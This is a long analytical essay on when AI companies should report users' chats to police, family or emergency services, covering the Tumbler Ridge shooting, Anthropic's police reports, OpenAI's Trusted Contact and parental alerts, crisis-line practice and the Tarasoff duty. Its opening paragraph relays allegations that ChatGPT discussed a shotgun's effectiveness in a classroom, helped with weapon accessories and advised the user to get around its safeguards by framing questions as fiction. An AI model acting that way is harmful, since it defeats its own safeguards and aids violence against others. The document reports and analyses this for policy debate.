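Later allegations concern ChatGPT's replies. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine didn't describe its sources. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, relays a further claim that ChatGPT helped with 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. OpenAI had closed the shooter's original account eight months before the attack, so any such exchange was probably on her second account. In that case, the reviewers in June 2025 could not have seen it, and a looser referral threshold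 would have made no difference to those messages unless OpenAI had also recognised the returning user.

### How OpenAI's threshold changed

A company's referral threshold is the set of conditions a conversation must meet before the company reports it. OpenAI described its threshold in August 2025, two months after the ban. It said it might tell the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

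Imminent harm is harm that is about to happen. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after the flag, so the reviewers may have applied the word correctly. A strict imminence test works well when a user writes on the morning of an attack, but badly when someone works up to one over months, even though police would then have far more time to intervene. It also works badly when users say little, because a reviewer can't show that an attack is close if the user never mentions a date.

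By February 2026 OpenAI had adopted its current, flexible criteria, which still require an imminent and credible risk but not a stated target, means and timing. In an April post restating the criteria, OpenAI described the risk as one "of harm to others", omitting the words "serious physical". Taken literally, that wording would cover a plan to punch someone, though elsewhere in the post OpenAI reserves its deeper investigations for potentially serious harm.

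The looser version should catch more people like Van Rootselaar, who may never write out a full plan. It will also lead to more reports about novelists, people with violent intrusive thoughts and people who say awful things when they're angry. Reviewers have to judge whether violence is close without necessarily knowing when, how or against whom it would happen. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree, and a user reading the policy can't predict what either would do.

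Nobody outside the company can check O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would report the same account today. The June 2025 conversations aren't public, and anyone who reads them now knows what happened afterward.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its reporting criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, so apparently before the killings. But the company didn't go back and report the account it had closed under the old rule. A company that lowers its threshold for reporting should review the cases it narrowly decided not to report, at least the recent ones. It can only do so if it still has the conversations, which is one of the better arguments for keeping flagged ones longer than others.

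### The threat to Anthropic's chief executive

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. A spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that this was the company's "safeguards process working as intended". The man said he had been joking. As of 4 September, police had not arrested or charged him, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*.

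If Anthropic thought an attack was about to happen, it called the police far too late, so it may have had another reason for the report. An Anthropic employee hinted at one when he told police that he didn't feel in danger himself. He explained that Anthropic doesn't take threats lightly and wanted the police to have a record of this one. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) recounts this from police records that the Standard reviewed.

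Anthropic's description of the threat is also a problem. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the company told police the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but didn't hand over the chats. That is a broader and more definite threat than targeting one person. Without the chats, officers couldn't judge whether the paraphrase was fair.

A transcript exposes much more of someone's life than a one-line summary. A reasonable compromise is for the company to send police the exact threatening words, the messages just before and after them, and anything that suggests the threat wasn't serious, such as an earlier joke about the same person. If police want the rest of the account, they can ask a judge for a warrant.

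### The Florida arrest

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote to Claude that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 27 September, she wrote that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic reported the messages, and deputies arrested her at home without incident. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sheriff told a local television station she later said she uses AI like a "diary".

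Court records list a felony charge against her, filed on 30 September, of making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where she would answer the charge, for 2 November. The public accounts of her case date from October, before any plea or verdict.

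The case for telling the sheriff was fairly strong. She named a place where people work, gave the time as right now, and came back to mention a gun. OpenAI's August 2025 threshold would probably have covered the first message on its own. But Dellinger quotes her as writing "This is 100% last chance I'm done", which could come from someone in despair as easily as from someone setting out to kill. A good report would have included that possibility, so that the sheriff could consider sending someone trained in mental health crises.

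Anthropic's published standards don't fully explain either decision. Its privacy policy allows disclosure if the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Its report on government requests uses a narrower test for emergencies, which is danger of death or serious physical injury. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes Tom's Hardware, a technology site, on the difference. The privacy policy's broader wording lets Anthropic report a user who threatens to smash a shop window, and it doesn't require the threat to be imminent.

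### When the company is the target

The Amodei report was one of at least nine that Anthropic made to San Francisco police in 2026 about threats against its executives and employees. Five of those threats came from conversations with Claude or customer support. In all five cases, the company gave police identifying information, such as names, phone numbers or billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted that the threat was credible.

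The San Francisco Focal describes two more of the five cases. In June a man in Oklahoma who couldn't get a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence and judged the threat credible, though Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said that the company "did what it was supposed to do", and he still uses Claude.

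In July another user threatened to bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported it the next day, after the time for the attack had passed. Its analyst told police he didn't think the threat was credible, because nothing had happened and the offices were closed that week.

If Anthropic's analyst didn't believe the July threat, it is hard to see how identifying the user was "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm. Anthropic might answer that a record helps police if the same person threatens the company again. That is a legitimate interest, and people in the industry have good reason to be afraid. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* recounts that, within days of the August messages, guards at Anthropic's offices stopped a man in the lobby who spoke of an executive being killed. But creating a record is a different purpose from preventing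 an attack, and a company that reports users to create one should state that purpose in its policy.

A threatened company is also a poor judge of whether to report the user. Its staff know the people at risk, and a colleague could die if they wrongly decide not to report, while a needless report means an unpleasant police visit for a stranger. In one case, Anthropic sent a South Korean user's messages and data to the FBI after he threatened its headquarters. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*.

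When the target is someone else, the worry is that the company will be too reluctant to report. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI stayed silent to protect its image, which OpenAI denies. The Florida case shows that Anthropic does report threats against other people, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it reports them as readily as threats against itself. The company should apply the same threshold whoever the target is, have someone outside the threatened team approve each report, and count reports of threats against itself separately.

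### The argument over readier reporting

The families argue that OpenAI had a warning about a person who went on to kill, and that it never reached people who might have acted on it. Police can also find out things that a reviewer can't, by checking whether someone owns guns, looking up earlier calls to the house, talking to a parent or knocking on the door. On this view, a company doesn't need to be confident that a user is dangerous, because its job is to pass the question to someone better able to answer it.

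This argument is strong, but it assumes that the police would have found enough to act on. Nobody can know what officers in Tumbler Ridge would have done in June 2025 with a report of violent conversations and no stated plan. A visit might have led to treatment or the removal of weapons, or to nothing more than a polite conversation. The police can also do all this checking only if the number of reports is manageable, and a much lower threshold for reporting could produce so many that officers miss the serious ones.

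Canadian politicians want the government to help set the threshold for reporting. Eby called for a national standard on when AI companies must alert the authorities, because otherwise each company sets its own. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, told OpenAI that the government would make changes if the company didn't do so quickly. British Columbia's attorney general has since asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also argues against leaving the decision to the companies. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

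A legal duty to report would bias companies toward reporting, though. If a company faces punishment for staying silent but no penalty for a mistaken report, its lawyers will advise it to report whenever there is doubt. This would harm users who have done nothing wrong.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposed lower reporting thresholds in the weeks after the shooting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he accepts that governments may regulate what a chatbot tells people, but he considers it a very different step to require companies to monitor what people tell the chatbot. He warns that if the threshold is too low, users "could face police investigations or worse". He also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots, because technology companies carry people's texts, emails and stored documents, and the same reasoning would apply to almost everything anyone writes.

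The comparison with email is weaker than it looks because an email has a recipient who can decide to call the police. In a chatbot conversation, the only other party is the company's product, and its replies may calm the user or make things worse. The company also already scans conversations and has staff read some of them. Geist's warning applies better to a duty to search for danger than to a duty to report what staff have already found. But even a duty to report might tempt a company to look less, since it can't be blamed for ignoring a threat it never saw.

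Geist argues that people should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, since in hindsight anyone would have made the report. That test is fair to the employees, who couldn't know what would happen, but less fair to the families, because OpenAI wrote the process itself and hadn't published the threshold when it made the decision. Geist agrees that the secrecy was wrong, and wants companies to disclose their standards and publish yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If the public then finds the standards too strict, he wants the government to develop uniform ones. He and Eby both accept that common rules may be needed, but they disagree mainly about how readily companies should report.

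Other critics object to predicting crimes from conversations at all. Common Dreams compares Anthropic's approach with the "pre-crime" policing of *Minority Report*, Philip K. Dick's story about arrests for murders not yet committed. The comparison fits the August case, where a man who says he was joking ended up in a police report. It fits much less well when police visit someone who has announced an attack and claims to have a gun, because they have long followed up such warnings from neighbours and teachers.

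NYU's Center on Tech Policy takes a middle position, requiring a credible, specific and imminent threat before a company reports a user to the police. If OpenAI has described the events of June 2025 accurately, this standard would also have kept the company from reporting the Tumbler Ridge account. A strict rule will leave some cases like this unreported, while a looser one will lead police to visit some people who were writing a story.

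### Can words typed to a machine be a criminal threat?

In Florida, prosecutors treated what the user typed as the crime itself, not just as evidence of a possible crime. This raises the question of whether a threat with no human audience can be a crime. Courts seldom had to answer that in older threat cases, because the defendants were usually addressing other people.

The Florida statute covers a threat sent or posted "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A prosecutor can argue that this describes a Claude conversation, since Anthropic's policies allow its staff to read flagged chats. The statute requires only that somebody could see the message, so the sheriff's office doesn't have to be the intended reader.

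The defence has a good reply in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), where the US Supreme Court held that the state must prove the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view the words as threatening violence. Someone who truly thinks of Claude as a diary may not be aware of that risk, because she doesn't expect anyone to read what she writes. The people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed made a related mistake when they assumed that their chats had the same legal protection as therapy.

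A jury might not believe her. "Last chance" sounds like an ultimatum, and people don't normally write ultimatums in a diary. She might have been addressing the sheriff, Claude or whoever she imagined was watching. The July bomb threat is an easier case because that user told Claude to call 911 and pass the message on, so he or she plainly wanted people to receive it.

The law punishes threats partly because they frighten people and force them to change their lives. A sentence that only a machine has processed frightens nobody until the company passes it on. If the sheriff's deputies felt threatened in September, it was because Anthropic had told them. Anthropic may still have been right to tell them, but it would be odd for the company's warning to complete the user's offence.

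Police can use a conversation to prevent harm without charging the user over it. It may justify a visit, a mental health assessment or a request to a court. Florida law, for example, lets police ask a judge to temporarily remove guns from someone who poses a significant danger. If officers find that the user has also scouted a building or recruited an accomplice, prosecutors can charge those acts and use the chat as evidence of intent.

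Prosecuting a user for words alone makes most sense when the user meant another person to receive them. Otherwise, the threat of 15 years in prison mainly discourages people from sharing violent thoughts with an assistant that might have talked them down. Police may sometimes need a charge to hold someone who seems about to attack, which could justify an arrest in an emergency but not pursuing the felony once the danger has passed.

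### Applying the thresholds to case C

In case C, the named colleague is an identifiable target, meaning someone others could recognise as the person at risk, and the user has the means because he has a gun. But he hasn't said he intends to hurt anyone or given a date. The table shows how one more message could change the decision, on a plain reading of OpenAI's wording.

| What the user adds | August 2025 threshold | Criteria since February 2026 |
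|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No report | Unclear; reviewers could differ |
| "Deer season opens on Saturday" | No report | Probably no report |
| "One day he'll pay for this" | No report | Possible report |
| A question about when the colleague leaves work | Probably no report | Probable report |
| "I'm doing it on Friday" | Report | Report |

The thresholds differ most in the middle rows, where the user's words suggest danger but don't describe a plan. The question about the colleague's hours is the most troubling of these. It would be harmless from almost anyone else, but from an angry man with a new gun it suggests he is working out where to find his target.

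Anthropic's privacy policy would permit a report in any row where staff believed in good faith that it was reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, but would not require one, even in the last row.

The company shouldn't call the police on the original messages alone. Buying a gun is lawful in many places, resentment of a colleague is common, and an innocent hunter could lose his job, or worse, if armed officers came to his door. But doing nothing would be reckless, so a reviewer should read the user's other conversations about the colleague or the gun the same day. If the assistant has asked what he plans to do with the gun, the reviewer should also read his answer. If he has asked about the colleague's hours, car or home, the company should report him without waiting for him to name a date.

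If the reviewer finds nothing more, the company should leave the account open and have someone check again after a few days. A ban would probably make him angrier, and if he opened a new account the company might not recognise him, as OpenAI didn't recognise Van Rootselaar. Waiting could still go wrong, because he might attack before writing another word. The colleague, who knows nothing of the conversation, would then be the one harmed by the company's caution.

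## Alerting relatives, chosen contacts and emergency services

In case B, unlike in case C, the only person in danger is the user himself, so the company can contact a friend or an ambulance service instead of the police.

### Why suicide risk takes a different route

OpenAI notifies police about imminent and credible threats to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it relies instead on crisis resources and on notices to parents or chosen contacts. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that called the police or brought in direct human support for a suicidal user.

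OpenAI gives privacy as its reason for not sending emergency services to users who may be suicidal, but there are other reasons. Suicide isn't a crime in most countries, and a police officer's powers of arrest and force do little for someone in despair. The number of visits could also be large. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that roughly 1.2 million people a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning. If it had sent emergency services to one in a hundred of them, it would have requested 12,000 visits a week.

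Still, the man in case B could die tonight, and his death would be as great a loss as the colleague's. He may also be unable to judge whether he wants help. About nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt don't later die by suicide, so preventing an attempt can give someone decades more of life. Privacy is a good reason to alert a friend before the police, but a much weaker reason to alert nobody.

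The companies' practices are also changing. Meta announced in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) that it is building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or a teenager talking to Meta AI may be at imminent risk of suicide. OpenAI now alerts families to some risks to other people through its notices about teenagers banned over violence.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

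OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) launched the feature on 7 May for adults with personal accounts. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses one adult in the settings and enters that person's email address and, optionally, a phone number. ChatGPT sends an invitation that includes the user's name and email address.
2. The contact has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.
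3. If software detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

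The warning in step 3 is the best part of the design. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the user doesn't get the warning, no reviewer will read the conversation for this purpose and the contact won't be notified. The warning gives the user a chance to reach the contact before the company does. But someone who regrets saying so much can also close the app, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing the contact after the warning would stop the notice.

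Leaving the chat out of the notice protects the user's privacy, but it makes it hard for the friend to judge how urgent the situation is. The same notice could follow a bad week or a night when the user has pills in front of them. OpenAI could let users decide in advance whether a notice may add one fact, such as "may have the means within reach". This would help the friend decide whether to drive over immediately or text in the morning.

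Although an hour is quick for a human review, someone who has overdosed may need help sooner, and the friend may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service. The feature may also have become narrower. The launch post covered talk of self-harm, but the help page now refers to suicide, which might exclude someone who cuts themselves without wanting to die.

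OpenAI hasn't published how many people use Trusted Contact, how many notices it has sent or how many were mistaken. A spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes a producer who opened her first ChatGPT account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it by voice, the assistant suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature wasn't yet available by voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone typing in distress. A suggestion at that point comes late, because the chosen contact would have to notice and accept the invitation the same night.

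Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the company should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people with experience of suicidal thoughts asked for a contact they could set up while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that the feature would reach people who have never told anyone, because those who are seriously suicidal often believe they are a burden. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, not wanting to be a burden was also the most common reason for confiding in a chatbot, so the people who most need a contact may be unwilling to name one.

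### Alerts to parents

A parent can receive safety notices about a teenager only after the two have linked their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other must accept. The notices are then on by default. If software detects a serious self-harm concern, trained reviewers look for signs of acute distress. If they find any, the parent gets a notice with links to support. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* stresses that parents can't read the conversations.

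In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that some of its alerts to parents would be false alarms, but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. The company also said it was working out when to contact police or other emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent during an imminent threat to life.

Meta's alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. They began in July 2026 in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta plans to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. They grew out of an Instagram feature that Ortutay (2026) reported in February, which alerts parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms associated with suicide or self-harm. In Meta AI chats, a dedicated system looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person reviews every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert. Meta alerts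 the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

We can state the reasoning behind that choice as a simple rule. Let *M* be the harm of missing a real crisis, *F* the harm of a false alarm, and *p* the probability that the crisis is real. Alerting does less expected harm than silence when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a missed crisis is 49 times as bad as an awkward conversation with a parent, the company should send an alert whenever the probability of a crisis is above 2%. Meta's choice is therefore reasonable for most families. But the rule assumes that a correct alert prevents the harm and that a false alarm does little damage. If a parent would respond with violence, a false alarm does serious damage, and even a correct alert may make things worse. Frequent false alarms would also lead some parents to ignore the alerts and some teenagers to stop writing to the assistant.

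Shauna Pomerantz, who studies childhood and youth at Brock University in Canada, calls Meta's alerts to parents a step in the right direction but expects teenagers to get around them with code words (Deschamps, 2026, *Meta to alert parents if their child discusses suicide with AI chatbot*).

The available tests suggest that OpenAI misses many cases. Testers for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Common Sense Media project behind the two-alerts-in-450 result, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. None of these accounts produced an alert. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the testers inferred that an account's history matters more than how serious a message is. If they are right, a teenager who writes about suicide on a new account may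 not trigger an alert. OpenAI disputes the findings, and its systems may not classify new accounts full of alarming messages as those of real teenagers.

An earlier test is less informative about suicide. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had adults pose as children on a linked account while watching the parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm sometimes produced alerts. Those about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations produced none, but OpenAI hadn't promised alerts for those subjects. The researchers didn't report a separate rate for suicide, and they noted that some alerts might not have been delivered.

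Many teenagers will fall outside the system. A teenager can choose not to link an account. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* promises to place users in the teen version automatically if they give a teenage age or the software estimates that they are under 18. But when the institute's testers registered as adults and told ChatGPT they were 13, it never moved them to the teen version over many days of testing.

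### How crisis lines decide to send help

For decades, crisis lines have had to decide when to alert others about a caller. In the US, counsellors on the 988 line first try to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe, such as moving pills out of reach or having a relative come over. They send emergency services without consent only if they believe the caller is at imminent risk and can't or won't help keep themselves safe.

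Crisis lines rarely send emergency services without the caller's consent, but doing so is fairly common in the most dangerous calls. The US agency that oversees 988 says fewer than 2% of calls lead to emergency services being sent, and some of those callers agree to the visit. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to the same network from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. In 24.6% of them, the counsellor sent help without the caller's cooperation. So even at that level of danger, a trained person could usually get the caller to agree. Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line for transgender people, refuses to call emergency services without consent.

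Companies can't copy these rates because their reviewers, unlike counsellors, have no established way to join the conversation and ask another question. They read a transcript of the user's conversation with a machine, perhaps an hour later. Companies could make better use of the crisis lines' experience by adopting the "warm handoff", in which one helper connects the person directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. An assistant could offer to open a live chat with a counsellor and, if the user agrees, pass on a short summary so that they don't have to start again.

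### What a dispatcher needs

An emergency dispatcher needs to know where the person is, down to the building and flat, and how to get in. The crew will also want to know what the person has taken and when, whether they are awake and breathing, and whether there is a weapon. A phone number lets the dispatcher call back.

A 911 call usually transmits the caller's location, and US rules require mobile networks to locate most callers to within about 50 metres. A 988 call doesn't include such a precise location, so a counsellor who wants to send help may have to ask for the address or get the police to trace the phone. An AI company has even less location information, unless the user has shared the phone's location.

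An accurate address is the most useful information the company can have, but the one a user types may be out of date, incomplete or somebody else's. The man in case B has given a street without a house number, and a crew can't check every house on it.

An IP address doesn't depend on the user typing it correctly, but it usually identifies only a city or region, and mobile networks and VPNs can put the user in the wrong one. In 2016, the journalist Kashmir Hill reported that MaxMind, a company that maps IP addresses, had used a Kansas farm as the default location for more than 600 million addresses that it could place only somewhere in the United States. Ambulance crews had gone to the farm looking for suicidal veterans.

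The company should use the IP address to find the right emergency centre and to check the address the user typed, but never to choose which home responders go to. If the IP address and the typed address conflict, the company should tell the dispatcher. Getting the customer's address from the internet provider would take another urgent request.

### Facebook's earlier programme

In 2017, Facebook began using software to find suicidal posts, with reviewers who could contact emergency services. In late 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in twelve months. Meta counts more than 19,000 referrals from Facebook and Instagram in 2025. The figures don't cover the same services, so they don't measure growth precisely, but the practice has become routine.

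Neither figure covers what happened when responders arrived. Some of those people are probably alive because of a referral, while others may have been joking or already safe by then. In 2019 Ian Barnett and John Torous argued that Facebook needed to be far more open about how the programme worked and whether it helped. The legal scholar Mason Marks warned the same year that such detection could lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary involuntary hospital stays, a criticism that Cheon and colleagues repeat in their discussion of AI companies. Facebook didn't run the software in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter.

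Meta intends to extend its practice of contacting emergency services to private chats with its AI, although it has published no outcomes from nearly a decade of doing so on social media. It should at least ask the emergency services how often they found someone in danger.

### Evidence of benefit and harm

No published study has measured whether a chatbot company's alert prevents suicides, so all the evidence comes from comparable situations.

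In the most encouraging trial, Cheryl King and colleagues randomly assigned 448 American teenagers, hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or attempts, to usual care alone or usual care plus support from adults they had nominated. Staff trained these adults and phoned them weekly for three months. When the researchers checked death records 11 to 14 years later, two people in the supported group had died from any cause, compared with 13 in the other group. Deaths were few, and the trial had found little effect on suicide attempts at the time, so chance may explain part of the difference. The intervention was also much more intensive than Trusted Contact, which gives adults an explanation of the role and a link to guidance.

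The evidence on forced intervention is more worrying. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors commit patients more readily than others. Among patients about whom doctors would disagree, being committed roughly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the next three months. This finding applies to people whose danger is unclear, and a company that refers ambiguous cases would refer many of them. It doesn't apply to someone who has already swallowed pills, since no doctor would hesitate to commit them.

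A police visit also carries the risk that officers will shoot the person. About one in five people killed in the Washington Post's records of fatal police shootings in the US had a known mental illness. These records cover every kind of encounter and leave out visits that end peacefully, so they don't measure how dangerous a welfare check is. They are still a good reason to ask for an ambulance or a mental health team where one exists.

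Fear of intervention can also keep people from speaking. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, and many clients believed that even a brief mention of suicide could put them in hospital. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were smaller or easier to control. Because everyone in the study had already concealed suicidal thoughts, these figures don't show how common concealment is. But they suggest that it helps to explain in advance what will and won't trigger action.

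No one knows whether people would hide as much from a chatbot as from a therapist. Some chose a chatbot because they feared what a professional would do, and they might leave sooner than a therapist's client would. OpenAI could learn a good deal from what users do after the Trusted Contact warning, such as whether they call the friend, keep talking or go quiet.

### When the person alerted is the danger

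An alert relies on the recipient wanting to help. If a parent's abuse is causing a teenager's distress, the alert may reveal to that parent that the teenager has been talking about it. The alert contains no chat text, but a violent parent could demand to see the phone.

OpenAI's controls offer little protection to teenagers with an abusive parent. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and that adult is notified if the teenager unlinks the accounts. OpenAI's instructions don't mention any exception for abuse, even though its reviewers will sometimes have just read about it in the teenager's messages.

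Reviewers should be able to withhold a notice from a parent when the conversation suggests that the parent is dangerous. Some teenagers would learn to make a false accusation to keep a worried parent from finding out, so reviewers should have another adult to alert instead. The teenager could name that adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when the accounts are linked. The parent shouldn't be able to see who was named.

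For adults, the danger is that relationships change. Suppose the woman in case A had named her partner as her trusted contact two years ago. After she leaves him, a notice would tell him that she may be suicidal and encourage him to get in touch, which would give him a good excuse to contact her while he is looking for her. She can remove him in the settings, but she may not think to do so while she is hiding in a friend's flat. A contact who wants to leave the role after accepting has to ask OpenAI's support staff, and OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* warns that this can take up to a week.

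ChatGPT should ask users every few months whether their chosen contact is still the right person. The warning before a notice should name the contact and let the user stop the notice. Some people would stop a notice that might have saved them, which is a serious drawback. But the feature depends on an adult's choice of whom to trust, and the user knows far better than a reviewer whether the contact has become a threat.

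### Applying the options to case B

The company shouldn't send anyone to the man's home on the basis of his first message alone. He is still talking, and the calls that Gould and colleagues studied suggest that people in great danger will often accept help if someone works to persuade them. Once he has confirmed that he hasn't taken any pills, the assistant should ask whether he'd like to talk to a counsellor or have a friend come over. If he chooses the friend, the assistant can help him write the text.

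If he has a trusted contact, the company should start its review without waiting to see how the conversation goes. The notice to that contact won't include his street, but a close friend probably knows where he lives. If he says before the review ends that he has calmed down and given the pills to a neighbour, the reviewer should see those messages too. A notice might still be sensible, because he could feel worse again by morning.

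But if he writes that he has swallowed the pills, the assistant should urge him to call an ambulance, and the company should offer to call one for him. If he agrees or stops replying, a member of staff should make the call. They should tell the dispatcher his name, his street, what he took and when, and explain that these details come from his messages. His billing address may supply the missing house number.

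The hardest case is a user who has overdosed on pills, keeps writing and refuses help. If the company respects his refusal, he could die because of a decision he made an hour ago, and the overdose may be affecting his judgement. The company should call an ambulance and tell him that it is doing so. He may never confide in an assistant again, and other people who hear about it may hold back too, but the call could save his life.

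OpenAI has described no such step for adults. If he hasn't chosen a contact, he will probably have to make the call himself.

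## The clinical duty to warn and whether it carries over

Psychotherapists have dealt with versions of case C for half a century. A patient says something in confidence that suggests he may hurt someone, and the therapist must decide whether to tell anybody. Most American states now have rules about that decision, and the people suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge want a court to hold the company to a similar duty.

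### Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. She was Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, consulted two colleagues and asked the campus police to detain Poddar for psychiatric observation. Officers picked him up, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then told staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no further steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

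Her parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. The California Supreme Court decided only whether the facts they alleged could support a claim, so it never ruled that Moore or anyone else had been negligent. The parties later settled.

American law doesn't normally require people to protect a stranger from somebody else. It makes an exception for certain special relationships, and in 1974 the court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient was one of them. Therapists had to give a warning if they knew, or should have known, that it was essential to avert the danger. The ruling also meant that the police could be held liable.

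The court then agreed to rehear the case. Its 1976 ruling, the one people usually mean by "Tarasoff", cleared the police. On confidentiality, the majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It replaced the duty to warn with a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which might mean warning her, calling the police or doing something else, depending on the circumstances.

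Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that some dangerous people would avoid treatment if therapists had to report them, and that others would come but hide their violent thoughts. He also thought therapists afraid of lawsuits would commit more harmless patients to hospital, and he expected the ruling to increase violence overall. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with part of the result but would have limited liability to therapists who had actually predicted violence. He doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for what a therapist *should* have predicted.

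### How later law narrowed and widened the duty

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender to his mother although he had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood. He killed a local boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child and a general warning to parents would have done little good.

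California's legislature narrowed the duty further in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. A 2013 amendment changed the duty's name from "warn and protect" to "protect" (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*).

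Courts have sometimes broadened the duty instead. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a patient's father told the therapist that his son was thinking of harming his former girlfriend's new boyfriend, whom the son later killed. A California appeal court held that a threat passed on by a close relative could count as a communication from the patient. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), a patient in Washington State killed his former girlfriend and one of her sons, then himself. Over the years he had told his psychiatrist about violent thoughts, but never that he meant to hurt either victim. The Washington Supreme Court held that the psychiatrist's duty could extend to anyone foreseeably in danger, even if the patient had named nobody.

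The duty to warn does not automatically cover suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a suicidal patient's parents. Psychiatrists can still be liable for failing to treat a suicidal patient with proper care, even where they have no duty to tell the family.

By Lior's count, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit them to, and four recognise no such duty in any form. Ten states base the duty on court decisions instead of a statute. Texas permits therapists to tell police or medical staff about imminent danger, but in 1999 its supreme court refused to make them liable for staying silent.

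HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, also permits disclosure without requiring it. Under its serious-threat exception, a health provider may share information if it believes in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. The provider may share it only with someone reasonably able to help, who may be the target of the threat.

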